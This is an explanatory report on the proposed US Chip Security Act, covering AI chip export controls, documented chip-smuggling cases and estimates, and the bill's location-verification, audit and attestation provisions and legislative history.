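# United States Proposals to Require Location Verification for Exported AI Chips

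## How US export controls on AI chips work and how chips are diverted

The Chip Security Act (S. 1705 in the Senate, H.R. 3447 in the House) is a bill in the US Congress that would direct the Commerce Department to require checks on whether advanced AI chips sold abroad have been diverted to China or another restricted destination. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and Congress was still negotiating over it in early December 2026. The United States already forbids most sales of these chips to China without a licence, but large numbers still arrive there. The dispute over the bill is largely about whether the government could detect diversion sooner, how it would do so and who would pay.

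### From designer to data centre

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of what training or running an AI model involves. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, whose rivals include AMD, also American. A single chip is of little use by itself, so server makers build servers that combine several, commonly eight, in one case with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Data centre operators install thousands of these servers in buildings with enough power and cooling. Some operators use the servers themselves, while others rent them out over the internet.

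Nvidia owns no chip factory, so TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), manufactures its H200 chip in Taiwan. Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo then build the chips into machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes customers who buy directly from Nvidia, from a server maker, or through a longer chain of distributors and resellers. A few big distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, handle much of the trade but rarely deal with the final customer. They sell to numerous, mostly small resellers around the world.

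This structure helps smugglers, according to Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Because the chips are made outside the United States, American law enforcement has fewer chances to notice or stop a diversion, and every resale on the way to the end user gives smugglers another opportunity to divert them.

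### Who controls exports, and what the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defence bill. ECRA allows BIS to keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them, and take any other lawful action necessary to carry out the Act.

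US export controls cover re-exports and in-country transfers as well as exports from the United States, and all three can require a licence. A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, such as from Malaysia to China. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, such as when a company in Singapore sells its servers to another company there. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls also cover certain goods that foreign factories make with American software, technology or equipment. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan to Nvidia's design can therefore be subject to US law even if it has never been in the United States.

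Entry 3A090.a of the Commerce Control List controls advanced AI chips based on their performance. BIS calculates a chip's "total processing performance" by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The entry covers chips that score 4,800 or more, and some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia's H200 performs roughly 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000.

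Commerce first imposed controls on chips of this class in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed every application to send them to China under a "presumption of denial", which made refusal almost certain, according to the law firm Fenwick. BIS relaxed this policy in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second now get case-by-case review. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the B200 still faces the presumption of denial.

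Under the relaxed policy, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter may send China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers. The policy covers only exports from the United States. Applications to send the same chips to China from a third country, such as Malaysia, still face a presumption of denial, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States first.

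Few AI chips were being exported legally to China in late 2026. EconoTimes's *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) summarises House committee records of the licences BIS approved between December 2025 and May 2026. They covered more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million for which companies had applied. The records, dated 11 May, list the chips as approved but not shipped. Some were shipped later, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then Beijing had restricted imports of Nvidia's H200, and about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending its approval.

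Until 19 November 2026, BIS generally did not require a licence for sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia unless the buyer had a parent company in a restricted country. An interim final rule that took effect that day, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires licences for those four countries and Brazil, with an exclusion for buyers that have American headquarters or an American parent. BIS cited the risk of diversion. The rule also requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese firms had until then been broadly free to rent chips abroad. Renting differs from diversion, in which the chips themselves move.

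### How diversion works

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power, lists cases in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that range from a college student with six chips to schemes involving tens of thousands.

The larger schemes tend to follow one pattern. A company in a country with no licence requirement orders servers and claims to be the end user. It may be a shell that exists only to buy them, or a real business that orders more than it could ever use. After delivery, someone repacks the servers and ships them onward with papers that conceal the contents or the destination. In China the rest of the trade can be fairly open, because selling the chips there breaks no Chinese law. Researchers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank,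 found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025).

The largest indictment so far became public in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, a California server maker. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the prosecutors' account.

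Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use, and false documents supported this claim inside Super Micro. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States and shipped through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. When Super Micro's compliance staff audited the purchases in August 2025, the servers they found in a rented warehouse were non-working replicas. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of these dummies. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes.

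Company-1 paid $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025, and reports of the case usually give that sum as the value of the diversion. Prosecutors allege that most of what Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, but they give a firm figure only for shipments between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million.

Parts of this account are still allegations. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and awaits sentencing in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says that its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

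Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100 chips (the H200's predecessor) in another case, which ended in a plea deal. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes charges, so far unproven, that three defendants sought millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment to China through Thailand. In early October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

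### How many chips have reached China

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) says that diversion is indisputable but its exact volume is unknown. The most detailed estimate, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, is that 466,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 211,000 to 1,086,000. Tavenner's figure of "over 450,000" for the same two years is consistent with this. Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI also converts the total into "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. On that measure, the estimate is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

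Epoch AI reached these numbers by combining two estimates. For the first, based on exports, it added up every publicly alleged diversion, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated and chips that might never have arrived, then increased it to account for undetected schemes. For the second, based on sales in China, it multiplied the probable number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the probable sales of each (about 200 to 12,000 chips a year), then added an allowance for buyers who avoid the grey market. Thousands of random draws from the uncertain inputs gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents for the first estimate and 700,000 for the second.

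The two estimates agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesses. The central assumption on the export side is that a quarter of diversion is detected, a rate Epoch AI bases partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI allows for rates from 10 to 80 per cent, and the implied total is eight times as large at the lowest rate as at the highest. Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres reportedly hold far fewer chips than it imported, together account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in the known cases. Neither case has been through a trial, and Epoch AI's model allows the Megaspeed contribution to be as low as zero.

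Earlier estimates point the same way but are not independent support. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from them. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, also started from the CNAS number and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. (The "over 450,000" above is a separate figure that counts chips.) Customs statistics offer a different kind of evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page presents this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

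China gets fewer AI chips through smuggling than through legal sales, but the smuggled chips tend to be more powerful. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, mostly models it had weakened to stay under the control thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled that year, or about one for every six legal ones. But the H20, the main legal model, supplied only about 220,000 H100-equivalents between its introduction in 2024 and the US restriction of April 2025, a third of the central estimate for smuggled computing power. If that estimate is right, smuggled chips provided roughly a third of all AI computing power in China at the end of 2025. At the top of the range, they provided more than half; at the bottom, they were a useful supplement to legal imports and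 domestic production. The estimates end in 2025, before the January 2026 relaxation of export controls and the disruption of several large smuggling rings, so smuggling could have risen or fallen since.

### Why BIS learns of so little

BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there. These methods sometimes work. Indictments and journalism have exposed more than ten schemes, and BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 well before the indictment became public. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). However, each device tracks only one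 shipment, and only until it is unpacked.

Export records are weakest at the points where diversion happens. Before November 2026, sales to Malaysia often involved no licence application. Exporters file shipment details with the government, but those filings describe the first sale, and a buyer who intends to divert the chips will name a plausible end user. Resales are harder to trace. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a reseller's actions only if they had "knowledge" of an intended diversion. They may not ignore warning signs, but they do not have to follow each chip through later owners. A foreign reseller is itself liable under US law, but its records are in another country, and US officials may need that country's help to see them.

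End-use checks have a related weakness. Inspectors need a list of what should be in the building, but BIS records show cumulative shipments to a buyer, not what the buyer has today. Most owners do not have to keep an inventory for BIS. Notice of a visit also gives smugglers time to prepare. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee quotes a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. The Super Micro indictment describes a similar method used on a larger scale. Inspectors will miss the substitution if they only count boxes and read stickers. They have a better chance of detecting it if they switch the servers on, but BIS has few people to send.

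Location verification means any method of checking where an exported chip is. One kind is a site inspection, in which someone visits the data centre, or watches by video, and compares the machines with the seller's records. Another is an attestation, in which a company formally states at regular intervals that it can account for all its chips and still controls them. A third kind uses signals from the chip, which most commonly answers a message from a trusted computer at a known place. The time the answer takes limits how far away the chip can be.

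## What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act had no final text as of 4 December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Congress was expected to release the package within days. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's draft included the act, but described the act's contents in a single line.

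The most recent complete text of the act is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), dated 28 June 2026. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, the lead sponsor of H.R. 3447, drafted it to add the act to the House's defence bill. The provisions that Congress finally adopts may differ.

The June text places almost all its duties on the Commerce Department. Commerce would study the options for seven months and report to Congress. Within a year of enactment, it would have to issue a rule making every covered chip sent to or moved within a foreign country subject to some accepted check for diversion. It would then review whether stronger checks are worth having.

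### Which chips and which movements

A "covered integrated circuit product" is a chip, computer or other product that falls under certain entries of the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them, so an eight-chip server counts as well as a bare chip. The definition also includes 5A002.z and related ".z" entries, which cover products that meet the AI chip criteria and that BIS already controls on other grounds, such as encryption. It extends to "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" as well, so a new product could be covered before BIS classifies it.

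Commerce would have to keep adjusting this definition so that it covers only products "designed or marketed" for data centres. Ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic are excluded. Because the test is the maker's design and marketing, not the buyer's use, gaming cards powerful enough to need a licence for China would need no check under the act, even if a buyer put hundreds of them in a data centre.

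The mandate applies when a covered product is exported, re-exported or transferred within a country. It is less clear about chips that are already abroad when the rule takes effect. A server installed in Malaysia in 2025 would probably need no check until its owner sold it or moved it to another country. However, a separate clause lets Commerce verify the ownership and location of any covered product that "has been exported", with no cut-off date, so Commerce could probably ask about older chips.

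The checks are meant to reveal illegal diversion to a "destination of concern", which is any country under a US arms embargo (including China, Russia and Iran) or any other country that Commerce adds. If a Malaysian buyer sold its servers to another Malaysian company without a required licence, that would be diversion, but the checks would not have to detect it.

Remote use is also outside the mandate. In its initial study, Commerce must look for ways to verify whether someone has illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip, but the duty that follows covers only diversion. A Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia would not cause any chip there to fail its check. BIS's November 2026 rule deals with such rentals through licensing.

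### The accepted checks

Each covered product would have to be "secured by a chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether it has been diverted. Despite the name, a chip security mechanism need not be part of the chip. It can work through software, through firmware (the low-level software built into a device), through hardware or by physical means. Huizenga lists four kinds:

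- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the place where the buyer is authorised to keep the product;
- periodic attestations that all covered products are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification, in which a "trusted landmark server" times the chip's reply;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce determines can show "with significant confidence" that the product has not gone illegally to a destination of concern.

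The bill joins the items with "or," so Commerce would choose among them. It could also vary the requirements by region and company according to the risk of diversion. For example, it might accept attestations from a large American cloud company in Malaysia but require pings from a new, little-known buyer there.

Supporters often describe something stricter than the June text, under which an inspector with a list of serial numbers could be enough. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill, summarises it as "requiring location verification technology for advanced AI chips".

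The text leaves much of the detail to Commerce, including how often audits must take place, who carries them out and how much warning the operator gets. The blogger Laiba Rehman, who has no legal training, objects to this in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman points out that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, and that an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. But the word does not rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could require them in its rule.

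A company making an attestation must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of such a company, or be an entity that Commerce has judged reliable. Commerce must also determine that the company "verifiably certifies" that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, from their operation to their disposal. A cloud company that owns and runs its data centres could plausibly certify this, but a distributor that hands servers over to a customer could not.

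This clause is loosely drafted in two places. The control condition mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign entity that Commerce considers reliable would have to certify. The condition also covers repairs only where the company does or directly supervises the work, and the text does not specify what should happen when a broken server goes back to its manufacturer.

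Two further phrases limit how much Commerce has to require. The first rule must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so it could not depend on technology that chipmakers have yet to develop. The duty also applies only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's report to Congress. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, said "to the maximum extent practicable" instead. The change gives Commerce more freedom, because the rule would not have to include pings for anyone if the report recommended only audits and attestations.

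Commerce would have to recommend mechanisms that "effectively detect diversion and smuggling," are technically feasible and cost-effective, and preserve American technology leadership. These aims can conflict, and the bill does not rank them.

### Who would be bound

The June text requires the product to be secured but leaves Commerce to decide which companies must comply, after asking for public comment on "the categories of persons subject to this requirement". Several companies might share the work. Nvidia or another designer would have to supply any software that responds to pings, but only the owner of a data centre can let an inspector in.

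The bill does not direct Commerce to apply the mechanism requirements to companies, such as TSMC, that fabricate chips but do not design them. Commerce could still ask these foundries for information, as it could anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, overseeing or shipping a covered product that is being sent abroad.

Commerce could use that information to keep a record of each covered product's location and current end user. Inspectors, who now have only cumulative shipment figures, would then have an up-to-date list. The record is optional, since under the Act Commerce "may" maintain it. Rehman argues that it should be compulsory, both to support enforcement now and because a future treaty on AI might need such records for verification.

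Some countries restrict data transfers across their borders or require companies to store data locally. These laws could prevent a data centre from sending location records to the United States. Commerce would have to explain in its proposed rules how the mandate would work in these countries and be flexible where their laws call for a different approach.

### Failed checks, tampering and penalties

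The final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a product has not been diverted to a destination of concern. The duty would apply even without proof that the chip has moved, for example when a server stops responding because of a power cut. The rule must therefore allow a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism before a report is due. Commerce would decide how long that is.

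The same duty would also cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable, spoof or get around a mechanism. An auditor who found loosened serial-number stickers, like those in the Super Micro indictment, might have to report them even if every server appeared to be present.

The June text makes a reporting requirement less certain. In the March text that Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" such a requirement, whereas in the June text it "may include" one. Another clause of the June text still directs Commerce to seek comment on procedures for submitting "such notifications", which suggests that the drafters expected reports. But the word "may" means Commerce could issue a valid rule without a reporting duty. Companies would then have to run checks but would have no obligation under the act to tell the government about failures.

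Huizenga's bill sets no separate penalties. A violation of the act, or of a rule or licence issued under it, would count as a violation of ECRA and carry ECRA's penalties. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000 (a figure it adjusts for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a $40 million sale of servers, the civil maximum would be $80 million. BIS can also revoke licences and bar a company from exporting, which might be the heaviest penalty for a chipmaker.

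A company would risk a violation if it shipped a covered product without the required mechanism, ignored a reporting duty in the final rule or made a false attestation. A failed location check alone does not appear to be a violation. Tampering appears in the text only as something companies may have to report, but Commerce could prohibit it by rule.

The June text also carries over ECRA's protection from public disclosure for much of the information that companies give to BIS. Like ECRA, it exempts BIS from the general statute on federal rulemaking, including that statute's provisions for challenging a rule in court. The Chip Security Act's own requirements to consult the public and industry would partly make up for this exemption.

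### The waiver

Commerce could waive any requirement of the act after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. It would have to determine that all of the following are true:

- the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness;
- requiring them is inconsistent with US national security interests;
- Commerce's powers under ECRA have not adequately dealt with the problems caused by a sufficient volume of foreign AI chips outside the mandate.

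Lost sales might help to show that location checks burden competitiveness, for example if a cloud company in the Gulf bought processors from China's Huawei to avoid the American checks. Commerce would still have to find that the checks were at odds with national security, that foreign chips were available in sufficient volume, and that its export-control powers had failed to solve the problem.

At least 30 days before granting a waiver, Commerce would have to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House committees on Foreign Affairs and on Energy and Commerce, and give them a "detailed quantitative analysis" of its reasons. The committees would not vote on the waiver, so Congress would need to pass a new law to stop one it opposed. The bill sets no expiry date for waivers.

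These conditions are demanding, but if the Commerce Department disliked the mandate, it might not need a waiver. It could recommend light checks in its report, and those recommendations would limit what the rule had to contain.

### What the act does not require

The June text lists several limits, most of them meant to reassure chipmakers. It does not direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop it from working outside a permitted area. It also does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, or a location verification mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. The list also mentions chips inside the United States and products that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres.

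Each of these limits begins with "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to", which is weaker than a prohibition such as "the Secretary may not require". Under this wording, the act cannot be read as an order to install kill switches, but it does not clearly stop Commerce from requiring them.

This makes little difference for some of the limits. The main duty applies only to products that move to or within a foreign country, so the act would give Commerce no basis for regulating products that stay in the United States. The definition also excludes products not meant for data centres, so the act would give Commerce no basis for regulating those either. But the limits on kill switches, geofencing and hardware changes have no such support elsewhere in the text.

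A company facing a demand for geofencing could argue that Congress plainly wanted to keep such features out of the mandate. Commerce could answer that Congress only declined to require them, and that the act leaves the department's other enforcement powers under ECRA intact. Commerce's reading is closer to the wording of the list, though the company's fits its apparent purpose. If Congress wants a firm ban on compulsory kill switches, it would be safer to include an explicit one in the act.

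The question could become practical later in the mandate, when Commerce reviews "enhanced" mechanisms. Commerce must examine ways to prevent tampering, and it may examine other methods of preventing the "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. Some of those methods could restrict what a chip does. Commerce would have to assess their cost, their effect on performance and any new vulnerabilities they might introduce, and estimate what smugglers would have to spend to defeat them at scale. It would also have to prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

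The bill could also allow companies to sell chips that carry the mechanisms to more countries. The initial report and the later ones must include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on these chips, but Commerce would not have to make or adopt any.

### The timetable

All the deadlines run from the day the act becomes law. If the president signed it on 20 December 2026, they would fall as follows.

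| Time allowed | Date | What Commerce does |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 20 December 2026 | Begins its assessment of possible mechanisms |
| 210 days | 18 July 2027 | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | 16 September 2027 | Publishes proposed rules |
| One year | 20 December 2027 | Issues the final rule and requires mechanisms on covered products |
| Two years | 20 December 2028 | Completes and reports its first review of stronger mechanisms |
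| Up to two years after that review | As late as 20 December 2030 | May require the stronger mechanisms |

The deadlines would give Commerce 60 days between its report and the proposed rules, then 95 days to collect comments and finish the final rule, though it could act sooner. After the 2028 review, it would conduct three more, one each year until December 2031.

Commerce "may" require the stronger mechanisms within the two-year limit, but it does not have to, even if a review finds them worthwhile. Rehman notes that the bill originally used "shall", and calculates that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. Under the June text, they might never become compulsory.

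### One shipment to Malaysia

Suppose that in March 2028, with the final rule in force, a server maker sells 125 servers to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Each server holds eight Nvidia B200 chips, for a total of 1,000. The sale may also need a licence under the November 2026 rule. The next steps depend on which check Commerce accepts for this buyer. The intervals and numbers below are examples, because the rule would have to set the real ones.

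If Commerce accepts audits, an inspector visits the building in Johor once a year with a list of the 125 servers and their serial numbers. In 2029 the inspector finds only 117. The operator says the other eight are away for repair and gets a reasonable time to show where they are. If it cannot, the location of 64 chips remains unconfirmed. The responsible company must then inform BIS if Commerce's rule includes a reporting duty. The chips could have been gone for almost a year by then.

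Attestation would suit the shipment better if the data centre belonged to an American cloud company. Commerce would first have to be satisfied that the company continuously controlled the servers, including when it disposed of them. The company would then state twice a year that all 1,000 chips were accounted for, and no inspector would need to travel to Johor. A Malaysian owner without an American parent could use this method only if Commerce had judged it reliable.

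In ping-based verification, a landmark server in Singapore sends each chip a request and times the signed reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after three milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 300 kilometres of Singapore, which is consistent with Johor and rules out China. If someone moves the chip to Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, the reply over fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds.

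A late reply does not prove the chip has moved, because a congested network can also cause delay. A chip that is switched off sends no reply. In either case the check fails to confirm the chip's location, and the operator has time to fix the problem before any duty to report begins. Pings could reveal a missing server within days or hours, depending on how often Commerce required them.

Commerce might also approve a combination, such as a ping when the servers are first switched on followed by video inspections. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already track processors for US government audits. Faisal reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt the software. If the Johor data centre ran it, Commerce would have to decide whether the software's records showed "with significant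 confidence" that the chips had not gone to China.

The owner might later sell 25 of the servers to another company in Malaysia. The mandate would apply again to this in-country transfer, so the servers' 200 chips would need an accepted check at their new site. The first owner could no longer attest to the chips' location, because it would not control them. If the buyer were not eligible to attest, the chips would need an audit, a ping or another method that Commerce had approved.

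## How the bill moved through Congress and how its text changed

The Chip Security Act began as two matching bills. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. Huizenga and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced H.R. 3447 in the House on 15 May. Each bill went to the committee that oversees export controls in its chamber, Banking in the Senate and Foreign Affairs in the House. Over the next 19 months, supporters rewrote the act several times and twice tried to attach it to the annual defence bill.

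### The introduced bill, May 2025

The first version was shorter and stricter than its successors. It would have given Commerce 180 days to require that every covered chip be "outfitted with" mechanisms that "implement location verification" before export. The bill did not specify how the mechanisms should work, but "outfitted" suggests something built into the product or loaded onto it. Companies with a licence or other authorization to export the chips would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with.

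Commerce would then have studied a second layer of mechanisms and required any that it found appropriate. The study had to cover "workload verification" (checking what kind of computation a chip is doing) and ways to change how an illicitly acquired chip works, such as a remote kill switch.

The sponsors presented the checks as a way to sell more chips abroad as well as catch smugglers. The bill's opening statement of aims said that better detection could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to more partner countries.

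### The July 2025 draft

A draft substitute text dated 15 July 2025 changed much of this. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) prints the changes over the wording of the introduced bill. ("ANS" stands for "amendment in the nature of a substitute", the formal name for a substitute text.)

The draft extended the deadline from 180 days to one year and replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by". It also added a list of accepted checks (audits, company certifications, pings and other methods), which remains in much the same form in the June 2026 text. The draft still required location verification, but the chip itself no longer had to be involved. An American cloud company could comply by certifying that all its chips were accounted for.

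The drafters dropped workload verification and the disabling of illicitly acquired chips from the list of topics to study. They added clauses on kill switches, geofencing, hardware changes and foundries. These clauses remain in the June 2026 text, with some rewording. The introduced bill had aimed the second layer at the "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, which might have covered a Chinese company renting computing power in Malaysia. The July draft narrowed that aim to diversion.

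Commerce also gained the power to waive any requirement of the act after giving Congress seven days' notice. It could do so if it had issued a new foreign direct product rule to extend US controls to competing chips made abroad and that rule did not deal adequately with the volume of foreign chips.

The draft still required companies to report credible signs of diversion or tampering, and Commerce to mandate any stronger mechanism it judged appropriate.

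### The first attempt at a defence bill, August 2025

Sponsors of smaller bills often try to attach them to the NDAA because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Each chamber's Armed Services Committee writes its own version. House members file amendments with the Rules Committee, which chooses the ones the full House will consider. Leaders of the two chambers then negotiate a single text, and they can add provisions that neither chamber has debated or drop provisions that one chamber has passed. Both chambers vote on the negotiated text.

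*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), dated 29 August, proposed adding the act to the defence bill for fiscal 2026. It largely follows the July draft, keeping the one-year deadline, the list of accepted checks, the reporting duty and the waiver.

The text was unfinished. Its first page is labeled "Discussion Draft", and the section on Commerce's records contains a bracketed question about what record the department would have to keep. The deadlines also conflicted, because Commerce had two years to assess the stronger mechanisms but had to report the results to Congress after one.

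The amendment did not become law, and the Foreign Affairs Committee was still working on the act as a separate bill in March 2026. Another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, got further in 2025. According to Faisal, it was dropped from the defence package after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing. Its removal still mattered in December 2026 because it showed that a chip provision could fail in the closing negotiations.

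### Committee approval, March 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 3447 on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors made the Super Micro indictment public. The case had given the effort "new urgency", according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

Bloomberg Law reported that the committee advanced the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted, but another account gives a tally of 42 to 0. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), lists the bill among 20 measures advanced that day and gives no vote counts. Both accounts could be right, because House committees often decide a question by voice and then hold a recorded vote later in the day if a member asks for one. In either case, the bill had support from both parties.

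The committee's text narrowed what the checks had to establish. The 2025 versions required location verification, while the March text, which Rehman quotes, required a reliable way to tell whether a chip had gone illegally to a destination of concern. If a buyer in Malaysia moved its servers to Thailand without permission, a location check would reveal the move, but a check that only rules out China and other restricted destinations might not.

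The March text also dropped the requirement that a chip be secured "before" it was exported, and instead applied to any covered product "that is exported". This fixed a conflict in the 2025 versions, which accepted an audit at the buyer's premises as one method, even though that audit can't happen until the chip arrives.

Members continued to describe the bill as a location verification measure. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House's select committee on China, said in the committee's announcement that the bill advanced the president's AI Action Plan "by implementing location verification". The March text allowed Commerce to require location verification, but also allowed it to accept audits.

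Huizenga said in the same announcement that the bill had benefited from "the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback". Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga's remark makes it likely that industry had some influence on the bill, but it does not show which changes came from companies and which from the administration.

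### Two amendments in June 2026

The sponsors had another chance with the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported. On 17 June, Huizenga prepared an amendment to add the Chip Security Act to the bill, and he prepared a revised version on 28 June.

The revision gave Commerce more discretion. It tied the mandate to Commerce's own recommendations to Congress and let the required mechanisms vary by region and company. The 17 June amendment had required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report failed checks, but under the 28 June amendment the rule "may" include one. The earlier version would have ensured that BIS heard about failures even if Commerce had chosen light checks.

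Compared with the August 2025 amendment, however, Huizenga's 28 June text was stricter in several respects:

- **Reporting.** In 2025 a company had to report only if it obtained credible information that something was wrong. In the June text, if Commerce included a reporting duty at all, a mechanism's failure to confirm that a chip had not been diverted would be enough.
- **Who reports and supplies information.** The 2025 duties applied to companies that had received a licence or other authorization. They might have missed many sales to countries such as Malaysia, which generally needed no licence at the time. The June text lets Commerce demand information from companies throughout the supply chain.
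- **The waiver.** The conditions are tighter, and Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice instead of seven.

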